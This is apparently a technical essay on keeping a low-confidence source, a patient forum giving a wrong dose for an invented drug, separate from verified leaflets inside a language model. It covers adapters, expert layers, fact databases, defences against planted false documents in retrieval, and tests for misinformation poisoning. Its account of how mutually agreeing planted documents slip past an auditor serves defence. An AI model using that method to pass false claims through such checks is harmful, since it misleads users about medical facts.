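The adapters also made the model less likely to decline a question. The original model declined to answer 3,189 questions, about 15% of the total. After learning one new fact it declined 758, and after learning ten or more it declined almost none. This is consistent with the habit Gekhman and colleagues suspected, of answering questions without knowing the answer.

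The low rank may be part of the cause. With r = 1, B is a single column b and A a single row aᵀ, so the adapter changes a layer's output by

BAx = b (a · x)

Within one matrix, every new fact pushes the output along the same direction b, and only the strength of the push depends on the input. The adapter covers many matrices, so its overall effect is more varied, but it has little capacity to confine a change to one subject. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

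They worked almost entirely with one model and didn't try stopping training early. In a small check on Mistral 7B with one new fact, the positive shift was larger than the negative one. Their new facts were also true and filled gaps in the model's knowledge, while a forum adapter would have to learn claims that contradict the base model. Using several adapters at once is a further problem, since Roland and colleagues' model became much worse at general text when they summed four.

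### One expert for each source

An adapter is small compared with the model it modifies. A developer can also give each source its own set of MLP layers, called an expert. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, trained models this way on eight sources, including medical papers, court opinions, news and Reddit comments. A label on each document determined which expert processed it. Training on every source updated the shared embeddings and attention layers.

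To test removal, they disabled one expert at a time and compared the model's perplexity with that of a model retrained without that expert's source. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Source | Expert active | Expert disabled | Retrained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
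| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| News articles (RealNews) | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling the expert removed most, but not all, of what the model had learned from each source. For medical papers, training on the source lowered the loss by ln(21.9/12.4) ≈ 0.57. With the expert disabled, the loss was still ln(21.9/18.6) ≈ 0.16 lower than in the retrained model, so more than a quarter of the benefit remained. The shared layers probably retained it, and Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert does not guarantee complete forgetting. On news, the model did worse than the retrained one, possibly because its shared layers had come to rely on the missing expert. The retrained models were slightly imperfect references because the researchers replaced the removed training data with old books.

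Training separate experts also prevents some sources from benefiting from the others. In the largest models, with 1.3 billion parameters active at a time, the Reddit expert had a worse perplexity on Reddit than an ordinary model, at 30.6 compared with 28.4. The expert for product reviews did better than the ordinary model, at 12.6 compared with 14.0. The researchers suggest that ordinary training helps sources that overlap with others. A patients' forum overlaps heavily with other medical text, so its expert might lose more than it gains from separate training.

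They recovered most of this loss by running several experts together. The weight of each expert follows from Bayes' rule:

weight of expert j ∝ P(text so far | expert j) × P(j)

An expert gets more weight the better it predicts the text so far, adjusted by P(j), its weight before the model has seen any text. With suitable values of P(j), perplexity on Reddit fell to 28.1.

This rule could do harm when applied to the two tiers. A patient might ask "whats the most talvexine i can take in a day", which looks much more like a forum post than a leaflet. If the forum's expert gave these words 20 times the probability that the leaflets' expert did, and both started with equal weights, the forum's expert would get 20/21, or 95%, of the total. The model would then probably answer 60 mg. To reduce the forum's share to about 5%, the developer would need starting weights of 400 to 1 in favour of the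 leaflets.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared their experts with a simple source label. In the smallest models, experts chosen by label had an average perplexity of 18.4, compared with 19.2 for an ordinary model that saw the label as a token. In the largest, the labelled model did better, at 13.4 compared with 13.8, and mixing the experts only matched it. Separate experts may therefore not improve a large model's predictions, so a developer would choose them because they can be removed.

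The same paper describes a stricter variant. After training the first eight experts, the researchers froze the entire model and added new experts for new sources. Each new expert started as a copy of the existing expert closest to its source. Adding eight of them lowered the average perplexity on the new sources from 17.0 to 12.5 in the largest model and left it unchanged on the old ones. Deleting an expert added this way restores the earlier model exactly, as with an adapter. A developer could therefore train on the leaflets first and add the forum's expert last.

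### Experts trained apart and joined later

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) adapted this variant so that organisations could contribute to one model without sharing their data. A hospital, for example, could train an expert on its own records and hand over only the expert.

The process starts with a public model, which here had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies the model's MLP layers and trains the copy, called an expert, on private data. The public MLP layers run alongside the copy during this training, but they and the attention layers stay frozen. Every expert learns to work with the same public model, which the researchers expect to make the experts compatible with each other. When they left out this step in the simplest version of their system, the average benchmark score fell from 44.4 to 38.8.

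A small component called a router decides which experts process each token. It holds one vector rᵢ for every expert i and scores the expert by rᵢ · x, where x is the token's current vector. The layer's output is

y = Σ_{i ∈ top k} softmax(r(x))ᵢ Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ is the expert, r(x) is the list of scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. Each owner trains the vector rᵢ along with the expert, while the public model's vector stays fixed. Joining the experts only requires stacking their vectors into one matrix, and removing one means deleting its layers and vector.

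Removing an owner's expert leaves exactly the model that the others would have built without that owner, because no other part of the model trained on the owner's data. In one test, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

An optional last step weakens this guarantee. It can improve the router by training all its vectors together, including the public one, on public documents chosen for their similarity to the private data. If the developer then deletes an expert, the remaining vectors still reflect that expert's influence. To remove that influence, the developer would have to go back to the untuned vectors, which lowered the average score from 47.8 to 46.7 in a version with four experts.

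The tuning matters more for factual questions. On five question-answering benchmarks, the public model scored 58.8. A version with eight experts, including one for Reddit, scored 53.2 without tuning and 59.8 with it. The four-expert version scored 58.6 without tuning, so the drop seems to come from the experts added later, for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit. Testing the untuned version, which allows exact removal, with its experts switched on would therefore have shown a loss on ordinary facts.

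Separate training also reduced general ability. A comparable model trained on all four datasets together averaged 51.5, while FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, but the jointly trained model used about twice as much computing. With equal computing and half the data, it averaged 46.3. The gap was widest in programming, where the jointly trained model scored 27.0 and FlexOlmo 17.3. FlexOlmo also gets larger with each added source. Its eight-expert version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

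Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news and creative writing from their web text, but the public model would still have trained on anything the classifier missed.

### Why an ordinary mixture of experts gives no separation

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models also have a router and experts, usually to save computation, but developers train all these parts together on all the data. The training loss does not reward sending different sources to different experts.

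If the leaflet and the forum post have the same wording up to the dose, the router gets the same vector from both, so both train the same experts.

Differences in style could lead the router to treat the documents differently, but load balancing works against this. Gururangan and colleagues explain that such models need load balancing, which pushes the router to use all the experts instead of relying on a few. If eight experts have exactly equal loads and each token goes to one of them, every expert receives 12.5% of the tokens. If the forum supplies 5% of the tokens and the router sends all of them to one expert, that expert's other 7.5% must come from elsewhere. Deleting that expert would remove the forum's content from the MLP layers, but 60% of the tokens that trained it would have come from other documents, and the attention layers would still have learned from the forum.

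### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning, a 2025 method, works on a smaller scale. It requires a model with a memory layer, which holds a very large table of slots. Each slot has a key and a value, much like an MLP neuron, but the model reads only the few slots whose keys best match each token. When the developer teaches the model something new, training changes only the slots that the model reads much more often for the new text than for ordinary text. The aim is to avoid changing slots that store other knowledge.

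By the interference formula, this should reduce general forgetting and spread to other drugs, because a fact that relies on other slots stays the same. It offers less protection against overwriting. The model reads the same slots for a leaflet and a forum post with the same wording, so learning 60 mg would change the slots that supply 40 mg. If the rest of the model is frozen, the developer can save the old values of those slots and later undo the update exactly by restoring them. But while the update is in place, the table has no separate entry for each tier.

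### Teaching a model to look facts up

All these designs still store the forum's claim in some set of parameters. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved facts to a database instead. Their limited-memory language models (LMLMs) learn from the start of training to look up a fact at the point in a sentence where it is needed.

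The researchers first had to mark the facts in their training text, about 3 billion tokens from Wikipedia. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a smaller model helped to filter out the worst annotations. They then trained another small model on the rest and used it to annotate the whole corpus. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value. In the training text, a lookup comes just before the fact it supplies. A sentence from the leaflet would look roughly like this:

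Talvexine has a maximum daily dose of {talvexine, maximum daily dose → 40 mg} 40 mg.

The model learns to write the request but not the reply, because the loss skips the returned value:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The second "40 mg" counts towards the loss, but the model can copy it from the lookup, so training does little to make the model memorise it. When the trained model writes a request, the software searches the database, inserts the closest match and lets the model continue.

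An LMLM with 382 million parameters did much better on factual tests than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. The tests were FactScore, which measures the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports; T-REx, which tests short factual completions; and PopQA, which here covers questions about little-known subjects.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
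|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| LMLM with the database disabled | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The LMLM came close to a model 18 times its size on two of the tests and beat it on the third. The LMLM also matched the ordinary model on general language tasks. In another experiment, moving a larger share of the facts to the database improved FactScore and the model's predictions of new text.

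Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning on the invented author profiles in the TOFU benchmark by deleting the database entries for 5% of the data, which required no further training. The resulting model did not differ significantly from one trained without those profiles. Its other abilities did not decline, whereas a conventional unlearning method (NPO) reduced them.

The results are less encouraging with the database disabled. The LMLM still scored 38.5 on T-REx, about three-quarters of the ordinary model's score, and its FactScore was only slightly lower. Some of these answers may be good guesses that a retrained reference would also make, but the researchers acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. The annotating model will have missed some facts, and the LMLM was then trained on those with the ordinary loss. Deleting the entry for "60 mg" would remove the claim from the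 database but would not show that it is gone from the weights.

The database can keep tiers separate in a way that no set of weights can. The published entries record no source, so a leaflet and a forum post would supply two values for the same request. A developer could add a field for the tier and write a rule in ordinary software that returns the leaflet's value whenever there is one. The rule would hold no matter how many posts repeated 60 mg, and the forum's value would remain available for questions about what patients report. A single command could remove the whole forum from the database.

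The search can return the wrong entry because it accepts any entry whose similarity in meaning to the query is above a threshold. If the leaflet tier had no maximum daily dose for talvexine, the search might return the maximum single dose. Zhao and colleagues list such errors as a limitation, but note that they are easy to trace. Lookups also add tokens, so training and use take more computation. The experiments tested only small models.

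More importantly, the database holds only facts that fit into three fields. A patient's description of a strange taste that lasts for hours wouldn't fit, so it would stay in the training text and the shared weights would learn from it as usual.

### Taking the names out of the training text

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to keep facts about named things out of the weights. Before training, a program found the names of people, places and other entities and replaced each with a placeholder such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but got a new one in the next, so the model couldn't connect facts about the same person across documents.

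When the finished model answers a question, software must also replace the names in the question and any supporting passages with placeholders. The model uses the placeholders in its answer, and the software then restores the names. This way, the model can find the dose in a passage about talvexine without having learned the name.

The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect and fine-tuned both on each benchmark. These are the accuracies for their 1.7-billion-parameter models after 20 billion tokens of training:

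| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (factual completions), no evidence | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD (questions about passages), no evidence | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with evidence | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with evidence | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, with evidence | 25.9 | 30.6 |

The knowledgeless model could answer almost nothing without evidence, but it did better than the ordinary model when given evidence. In tests of models trained on 10 billion tokens, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.4 when the search had found the right passage, compared with 86.1 for the ordinary model. When the search had missed the passage, the knowledgeless model scored 62.7 and the ordinary model scored 54.3. The knowledgeless model also declined to answer more often. Other ways of disturbing the training text, such as masking random words or shuffling the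 names, gave only marginal improvements.

The method resolves the conflict over talvexine's dose by removing both the verified and the doubtful answer from the weights. The quality of each answer then depends on the passages that the system finds. This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants the leaflets' contents stored in the weights. The knowledgeless models also had a higher loss in pretraining, and the largest had only 3 billion parameters.

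The program missed an estimated 10% to 13% of the names, and the researchers say that these were more likely to be rare ones, so it would be more likely to miss obscure drugs, in both leaflets and posts. The method also keeps all the numbers. A sentence such as "The maximum daily dose of PRODUCT7 is 60 mg" would still teach the model that 60 mg is a common limit, so a large forum could influence the model's guesses about every drug.

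### Comparing the designs

Each design gives up some joint learning in return for cleaner removal:

| Design | What stays shared | What the developer can remove exactly | What joint learning is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged LoRA adapter | The frozen base | All that the adapter learned | The base learns nothing from the forum |
| DEMix, trained on all sources together | Embeddings and attention, which every source updates | Nothing, because shared layers keep traces | The MLP layers of different sources don't learn from each other |
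| FlexOlmo | The frozen public model | An expert and all it learned, if nobody tuned the router afterwards | The public model and the experts learn nothing from an owner's private data |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | All parameters, in principle | Nothing | None |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Everything, including the slots that change | The latest update, if the developer saved the old slots | The rest of the model learns nothing from the new text |
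| LMLM | All the weights | Database entries, but not traces in the weights | The weights learn few of the facts in the database |
| Knowledgeless model | All the weights | Stored passages, but not names the program missed | The weights connect almost no facts across documents |

Adapters and late-added experts depend on a base that stays frozen. If the developer later trains the base on new leaflets, the forum's module will no longer fit it exactly and may need retraining.

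A database can store doses and use a simple rule to rank the leaflet above the forum. Patients' descriptions of side effects don't fit into database entries, but an adapter or expert could learn them. A developer could combine the two approaches by training the forum's module on posts in which every dose is written as a database lookup, with the returned value left out of the loss. The module would then learn how patients write about talvexine, with less training on the 60 mg limit. None of these groups tested this combination, and its success would depend on how many doses the annotating model missed.

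## Using both tiers at once, and testing for contamination

A single question can need both tiers. A patient might write, "Talvexine leaves a metallic taste in my mouth for hours. Do other people get this, and can I take more than 40 mg?" The forum probably has the better answer to the first part, and only the leaflet has a verified answer to the second. Whichever way the developer has separated the tiers, the system must choose which parameters or documents to use, combine the information from them, and resolve any conflict about the dose.

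### Choosing the tier

The simplest arrangement leaves the choice to a person. In GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, each MLP layer computes

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and the operator sets each module's mᵢ to 0 or 1 for a whole deployment. This works well when a virology laboratory should have virology and the public should not. The patient above needs the forum for half a question, and someone who switches it on to ask about side effects will probably leave it on when asking about doses.

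The operator could also set the forum parameters to a strength between 0 and 1. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised one module's strength, performance on its subject returned to the level of an ordinary model, and performance on general text stayed the same. Where the sources give conflicting doses, however, the answer would switch at a threshold. Suppose the leaflet gives "40" a lead of 3 points over "60", and the forum parameters add 5 points to "60" at full strength. If the effect is proportional to strength, the answer changes from "40" to "60" at a strength of 0.6. Every drug would have its own threshold, so no single setting would suit them all.

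A classifier could instead set the switch for each question. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 questions ask only for a dose, 100 ask what patients report, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both. It would wrongly turn the forum on for 45 dose questions and wrongly leave it off for 5 of the others. Turning it on by mistake can produce a dangerous answer, while leaving it off by mistake only withholds some descriptions, so the developer should keep the forum off when the classification is uncertain. The patient's double question fits neither class, so the system would have to split it in two first.

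Published results may not reflect these errors. Ghosal and colleagues chose the right sink neurons for each question themselves, but in real use a program would have to pick the source from about six million articles.

A learned router like *FlexOlmo*'s can draw on both tiers within one answer, because it chooses experts for each token. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) trains such a router on only 5% of the data. But a router may favour the forum when a question sounds like a forum post, as DEMix's weights can. It can also switch experts mid-sentence, so an answer might begin "The official limit is" with the leaflets' expert and get the number from the forum's expert. Checking for this would be laborious, because a 100-token answer from a model with 32 routed layers involves 3,200 routing choices.

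### One residual stream

Active modules add their outputs to the same residual stream. If the leaflets' parameters contribute a vector a and the forum's contribute b, later layers receive only a + b, and many other pairs of vectors have the same sum. Those layers can distinguish the tiers only if the modules have learned to write in recognisably different directions. Neither GRAM nor the sink-neuron methods include a training step that teaches modules to do this.

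A developer could avoid the mixture by running the model twice. The first run, with the forum module off, would answer the dose question, and the second, with it on, would describe what patients report. Ordinary software would then label the two answers and put them into a final prompt. The model would still have to resolve the conflict between them, but researchers know more about conflicts in prompts than about conflicts between modules.

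### Stored facts against text in the prompt

A false statement in the prompt often overrides a fact that the model has stored, and its wording makes a large difference. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, tested this with facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They used three pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version that had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable answers. The prompt contained either one false sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or a short passage that supported the same claim with invented details. These are the shares of prompts on which the models followed the false text:

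| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more resistant to a bare assertion but did little to protect them against a coherent story, which is what many forum posts are. A patient's post saying that 40 mg did nothing, a doctor raised the dose to 60 mg and the pain then stopped would probably persuade a model more than the number alone. Models also probably store the dose of a rare drug less firmly than Messi's sport. However, these small models may be easier to mislead than current commercial ones.

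Whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt depends heavily on a few attention heads in its later layers. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt lowered the base models' reliance on a false sentence in the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random late heads had almost no effect. A developer could suppress these heads to make a model rely more on its stored facts. But the heads carry information from the prompt regardless of its tier, so suppressing them would probably also make the model ignore a leaflet included in the prompt.

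Training a model to handle retrieved text presents a similar difficulty. *Parenting* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow passages that contain an answer, even when they contradict its memory, and to ignore passages that don't. Too much training on either skill can harm the other, so the method scores every weight matrix for its importance to each skill. It trains the matrices important to only one skill separately from those important to the other, and gives those important to both their own training task. But the "noise" in this training consists of irrelevant passages. A forum post with the wrong dose is relevant and answers the question, so this training would push the model towards 60 mg.

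### Keeping doubtful passages away from the final answer

An external store moves the conflict between sources into the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question. If the search returns the leaflet and three forum posts, the model reads the forum's claim just before answering, even if the claim is absent from its weights.

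Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, argue that instructions can't fully solve this. An attention head's output at position t is

oₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ vᵢ, with αₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₜⱼ)

where vᵢ is the information from an earlier token i and sₜᵢ is how well that token matches what the head is looking for. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token has some weight, including those in a false passage. The model has to attend to a passage to judge whether it is suspicious, and by then the passage has already entered the residual stream. An instruction to ignore it can reduce its weight but can't guarantee a weight of zero.

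Yu and colleagues call this an informal interpretation, not a theorem. A proof would have to rule out every possible instruction and attention pattern. The argument also gives little indication of how often an answer changes. A forum post that moves the scores by 0.1 has influenced the model, but if "40" leads by 3 points, the model still answers correctly.

Their system therefore keeps the original passages away from the component that writes the answer. It has four parts, each a language model or program with limited access:

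1. The Extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short claims, such as "talvexine, maximum daily dose, 60 mg".
2. The Auditor sees only the claims and gives each one a risk score.
3. The Gate decides whether the accepted claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the accepted claims alone.

The risk score is

R = I × (1 − S)

where S is the share of claims from other documents about the same thing that agree with the claim, and I measures how much the answer changes without it. The Auditor rejects claims with a score above 0.65.

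The researchers planted a false document for each question in five collections and counted how often the model endorsed the false claim in its final answer. The rate was 27.5% with ordinary RAG, 14.3% with the best competing defence and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. In a separate comparison on two of the collections, telling the model to look for contradictions reduced the rate only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes noted a contradiction and endorsed the false claim anyway. The rate fell to 10% when the model first had to classify the documents as dangerous or safe.

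The drawback of this protection is that Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when no one had planted anything. Its answers were correct more often than ordinary RAG's, but it correctly answered about 49% of all questions, compared with about 53% for ordinary RAG. The low rate of endorsement is also uncertain, since on one collection it was 2.0% in the main test but 26.5% in a second sample of 100 questions.

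The attention argument may explain less of the result than the paper suggests. When the researchers removed the Auditor in that experiment, the rate rose from 6% to 41%, even though the Synthesizer apparently still saw only extracted claims. Filtering the claims therefore seems to matter at least as much as hiding the original wording, since putting a false dose in a list does not correct it.

The Auditor's main signal, agreement between documents, favors the low-confidence tier here. Suppose the search returns one leaflet with the official dose and nine posts that say 60 mg. Eight of the nine other documents agree with any given post, so S is 0.89 and the post's claim passes even at the highest possible influence (I). No document agrees with the leaflet, so S is 0, and the Auditor rejects the official dose if I is above 0.65. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness when several planted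 documents supported each other, and 70.3% of those attacks got past the Auditor.

The program can also count two different doses as agreeing. It treats two claims as agreeing when they describe the same relation and more than half of the distinct words across their two answers appear in both. "40 mg" and "60 mg" share one word out of three, so they count as disagreeing. But "40 mg per day" and "60 mg per day" share three out of five, so they count as agreeing.

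A developer with two labelled tiers could fix both problems with the kind of rule used in a fact database, ranking the leaflet's dose above the forum's. Forum claims could still reach the Synthesizer under the heading "patients report". Yu and colleagues recommend adding information about the authority of sources, but they haven't tested it.

### A correct answer can hide a changed decision

Direct questions, the obvious test for contamination, can miss a lot of it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false capital appeared in 1,000 added statements. For comparison, they trained matched models on the same number of true statements, in the same positions and with the same random seeds.

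They then used the models' answers in a game. A board shows eight cities, and a simple program tries to find a country's capital by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in four places, so the program can recover from one wrong answer. The program always follows the same rule, so any change in its choices must come from the model.

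The table gives four of the eight models. The first column is how often the model preferred the false capital when asked directly, after false training:

| Model | False capital, direct | False capital in game, true training | False capital in game, false training | Correct in game, true training | Correct in game, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
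| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The damage looked almost total on direct questions, but only a minority of games ended with the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. A model that answers some questions from the true fact and others from the false one can lead the program to a third city. Similarly, a model that had learned both 40 mg and 60 mg might recommend a dose that appears in neither source.

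The opposite mismatch is more worrying for a developer who relies on direct questions. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still scored the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases. These facts seemed unaffected, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 in the next smallest. Two models trained on true statements with different seeds differed in this way in only about 3 games at the smallest size and 1.5 at the next. The true capital's average lead in the smallest model had shrunk from 18.4 points per token to 0.15, so the model barely passed the direct test.

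Training a model to give correct answers didn't always correct its decisions. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on data in which false statements had completely replaced the true ones, then corrected it by training it on the true ones. It preferred the correct capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model with the same correction but no false training scored 88.4% in the game. When the original data had included both true and false statements, corrected models scored 82.7%. That case is closer to the two tiers, because the leaflets would remain in the corpus. Only one small model provided a usable comparison, because the others often lost the ability to play even without false training.

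Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts that turned a police report about Australian bushfires into a claim that 183 people had been arrested for arson. Arson arrests were presented as fact in 15 of 36 answers, but only 7 of those 15 gave the number 183, so a search for "183" would have missed the other 8. Similarly, a developer who searched a model's answers for "60 mg" could miss a broader lesson such as "the official limit is too cautious".

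These models were trained on a lot of false text. False documents made up about a third of the training tokens for the Qwen2.5 models that had 1,000 statements per country. The training also changed shared weights, and nobody has run the game on a model with separate tiers.

### A test with four models

A developer could test a barrier with 2,000 invented drugs. Each drug has a leaflet with a dose chosen at random from ten values and forum posts that give a different random dose. Some false doses appear in one post and others in a hundred. The developer then compares four models:

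- The verified-only model trains on the leaflets alone and serves as the retrained reference.
- The mixed model trains on both tiers in the ordinary way.
- The separated model trains on both tiers with a barrier, and the developer tests it with the forum's parameters off.
- The same separated model takes the tests again with the forum's parameters on.

Each model answers a direct question about every dose and several rewordings of it, including some in the style of a patient. It also makes decisions that depend on the dose when the prompt doesn't ask for the dose itself. For example, a pharmacist may ask how many 20 mg tablets cover ten days at the maximum daily dose. The answer is 20 tablets if the limit is 40 mg and 30 if it is 60 mg. The developer records the model's stated certainty in the leaflet's dose and how much higher that dose scores than the forum's. A shrinking gap between the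 scores can reveal damage before any answer changes.

For the relearning test, the developer fine-tunes copies of the models on the forum's doses for half of the drugs. After each of several fixed numbers of steps, the developer asks the copies for the forum's doses for the other half. A model that never saw the forum before this fine-tuning can only guess those doses.

The figures below are invented. The last two columns are alternative results for the separated model with the forum on:

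| Measure | Verified only | Mixed | Forum off | Forum on, clean use | Forum on, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet's dose, direct question | 94% | 41% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Leaflet's dose, reworded question | 91% | 37% | 91% | 90% | 78% |
| Decision that fits the leaflet | 86% | 33% | 85% | 85% | 54% |
| Average certainty in the leaflet's dose | 88% | 45% | 87% | 86% | 63% |
| Forum's dose when asked what patients report | 4% | 71% | 4% | 70% | 72% |
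| Untaught forum doses after 100 steps of relearning | 11% | 58% | 12% | – | – |

Removal is clean if the forum-off column matches the verified-only column in every row. If the fifth forum-off entry were 45% and the others stayed the same, the forum's claims would still be in the shared weights. Use is clean if the forum-on column matches the verified-only column in the first four rows and the mixed column in the fifth. If the fifth forum-on entry were 5%, the reserved parameters would have learned almost nothing.

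The contaminated model passes the direct question with 92% and fails on decisions. A developer who stopped after the first row would release it.

With 2,000 drugs, the standard error of a score near 93% is about 0.6 points, so a one-point difference could be chance. Training several verified-only models with different seeds would show how much scores normally vary. Another control would be a mixed model whose posts give the correct doses. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on false material lowered a model's score on a broad knowledge test by 4.39 points, but matched training on true material accounted for all but 0.31 points of that drop.

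The developer should then repeat the test with the real classifier or router choosing the tier. If a classifier wrongly switched on the contaminated forum parameters for 5% of decision questions, overall accuracy would be 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 54 ≈ 83.5%, only about 1.5 points lower than if it always chose the right tier. Scoring the misclassified questions separately would make the problem much easier to see.

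### Would instruction tuning undo the separation?

Instruction tuning updates the weights after pretraining and could move forum content into the shared part, for example if the tuning examples contain answers the model wrote with the forum on. Roland and colleagues didn't test this for GRAM. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test it for NULLs either, but they suggest adding a penalty during tuning to preserve the separation.

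*Train Separately, Merge Together*, the closest practical attempt, reports that freezing all the shared layers, as *FlexOlmo* does, worked for pretraining but not for later training. Its method therefore lets each expert change its own copy of the shared layers and then averages the copies. With five experts, a fifth of the forum's changes to those layers would remain after the developer deleted the forum's expert. If the developer had kept the five copies, averaging the other four would remove those changes, but a router trained on all five experts might still reflect the forum.

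Evidence from ordinary models is more encouraging. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identified individual neurons that Qwen2.5-7B relies on to recall facts about a particular person or thing. The mapping between these neurons and their subjects was nearly unchanged after instruction tuning, and the neuron for Barack Obama was the same. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) likewise found that knowledge in MLP layers tends to stay in the same components during later training, and it describes skills that depend on attention as more likely to move. Reserved MLP neurons may therefore survive tuning better than reserved attention heads, although none of these models had reserved parameters.

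The influence of a model's knowledge can change even when the knowledge stays in place. Pandere and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads controlled whether a model used its memory or the prompt before and after instruction tuning, yet the tuned models followed a false sentence far less often. A strength setting that limited the forum's influence before tuning might not do so afterwards, so the developer would have to repeat the four-model test.

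Strict gradient masking can protect at least the switched-off model. If the developer later tunes only the shared weights, with the forum's parameters off and with examples that contain nothing from the forum, the result is still identical to a verified-only model with the same seed, tuned in the same way. But the forum's parameters were trained to work with the shared weights as they were before tuning, so they may need retraining on the forum posts, with the tuned weights frozen, before anyone switches them on again.
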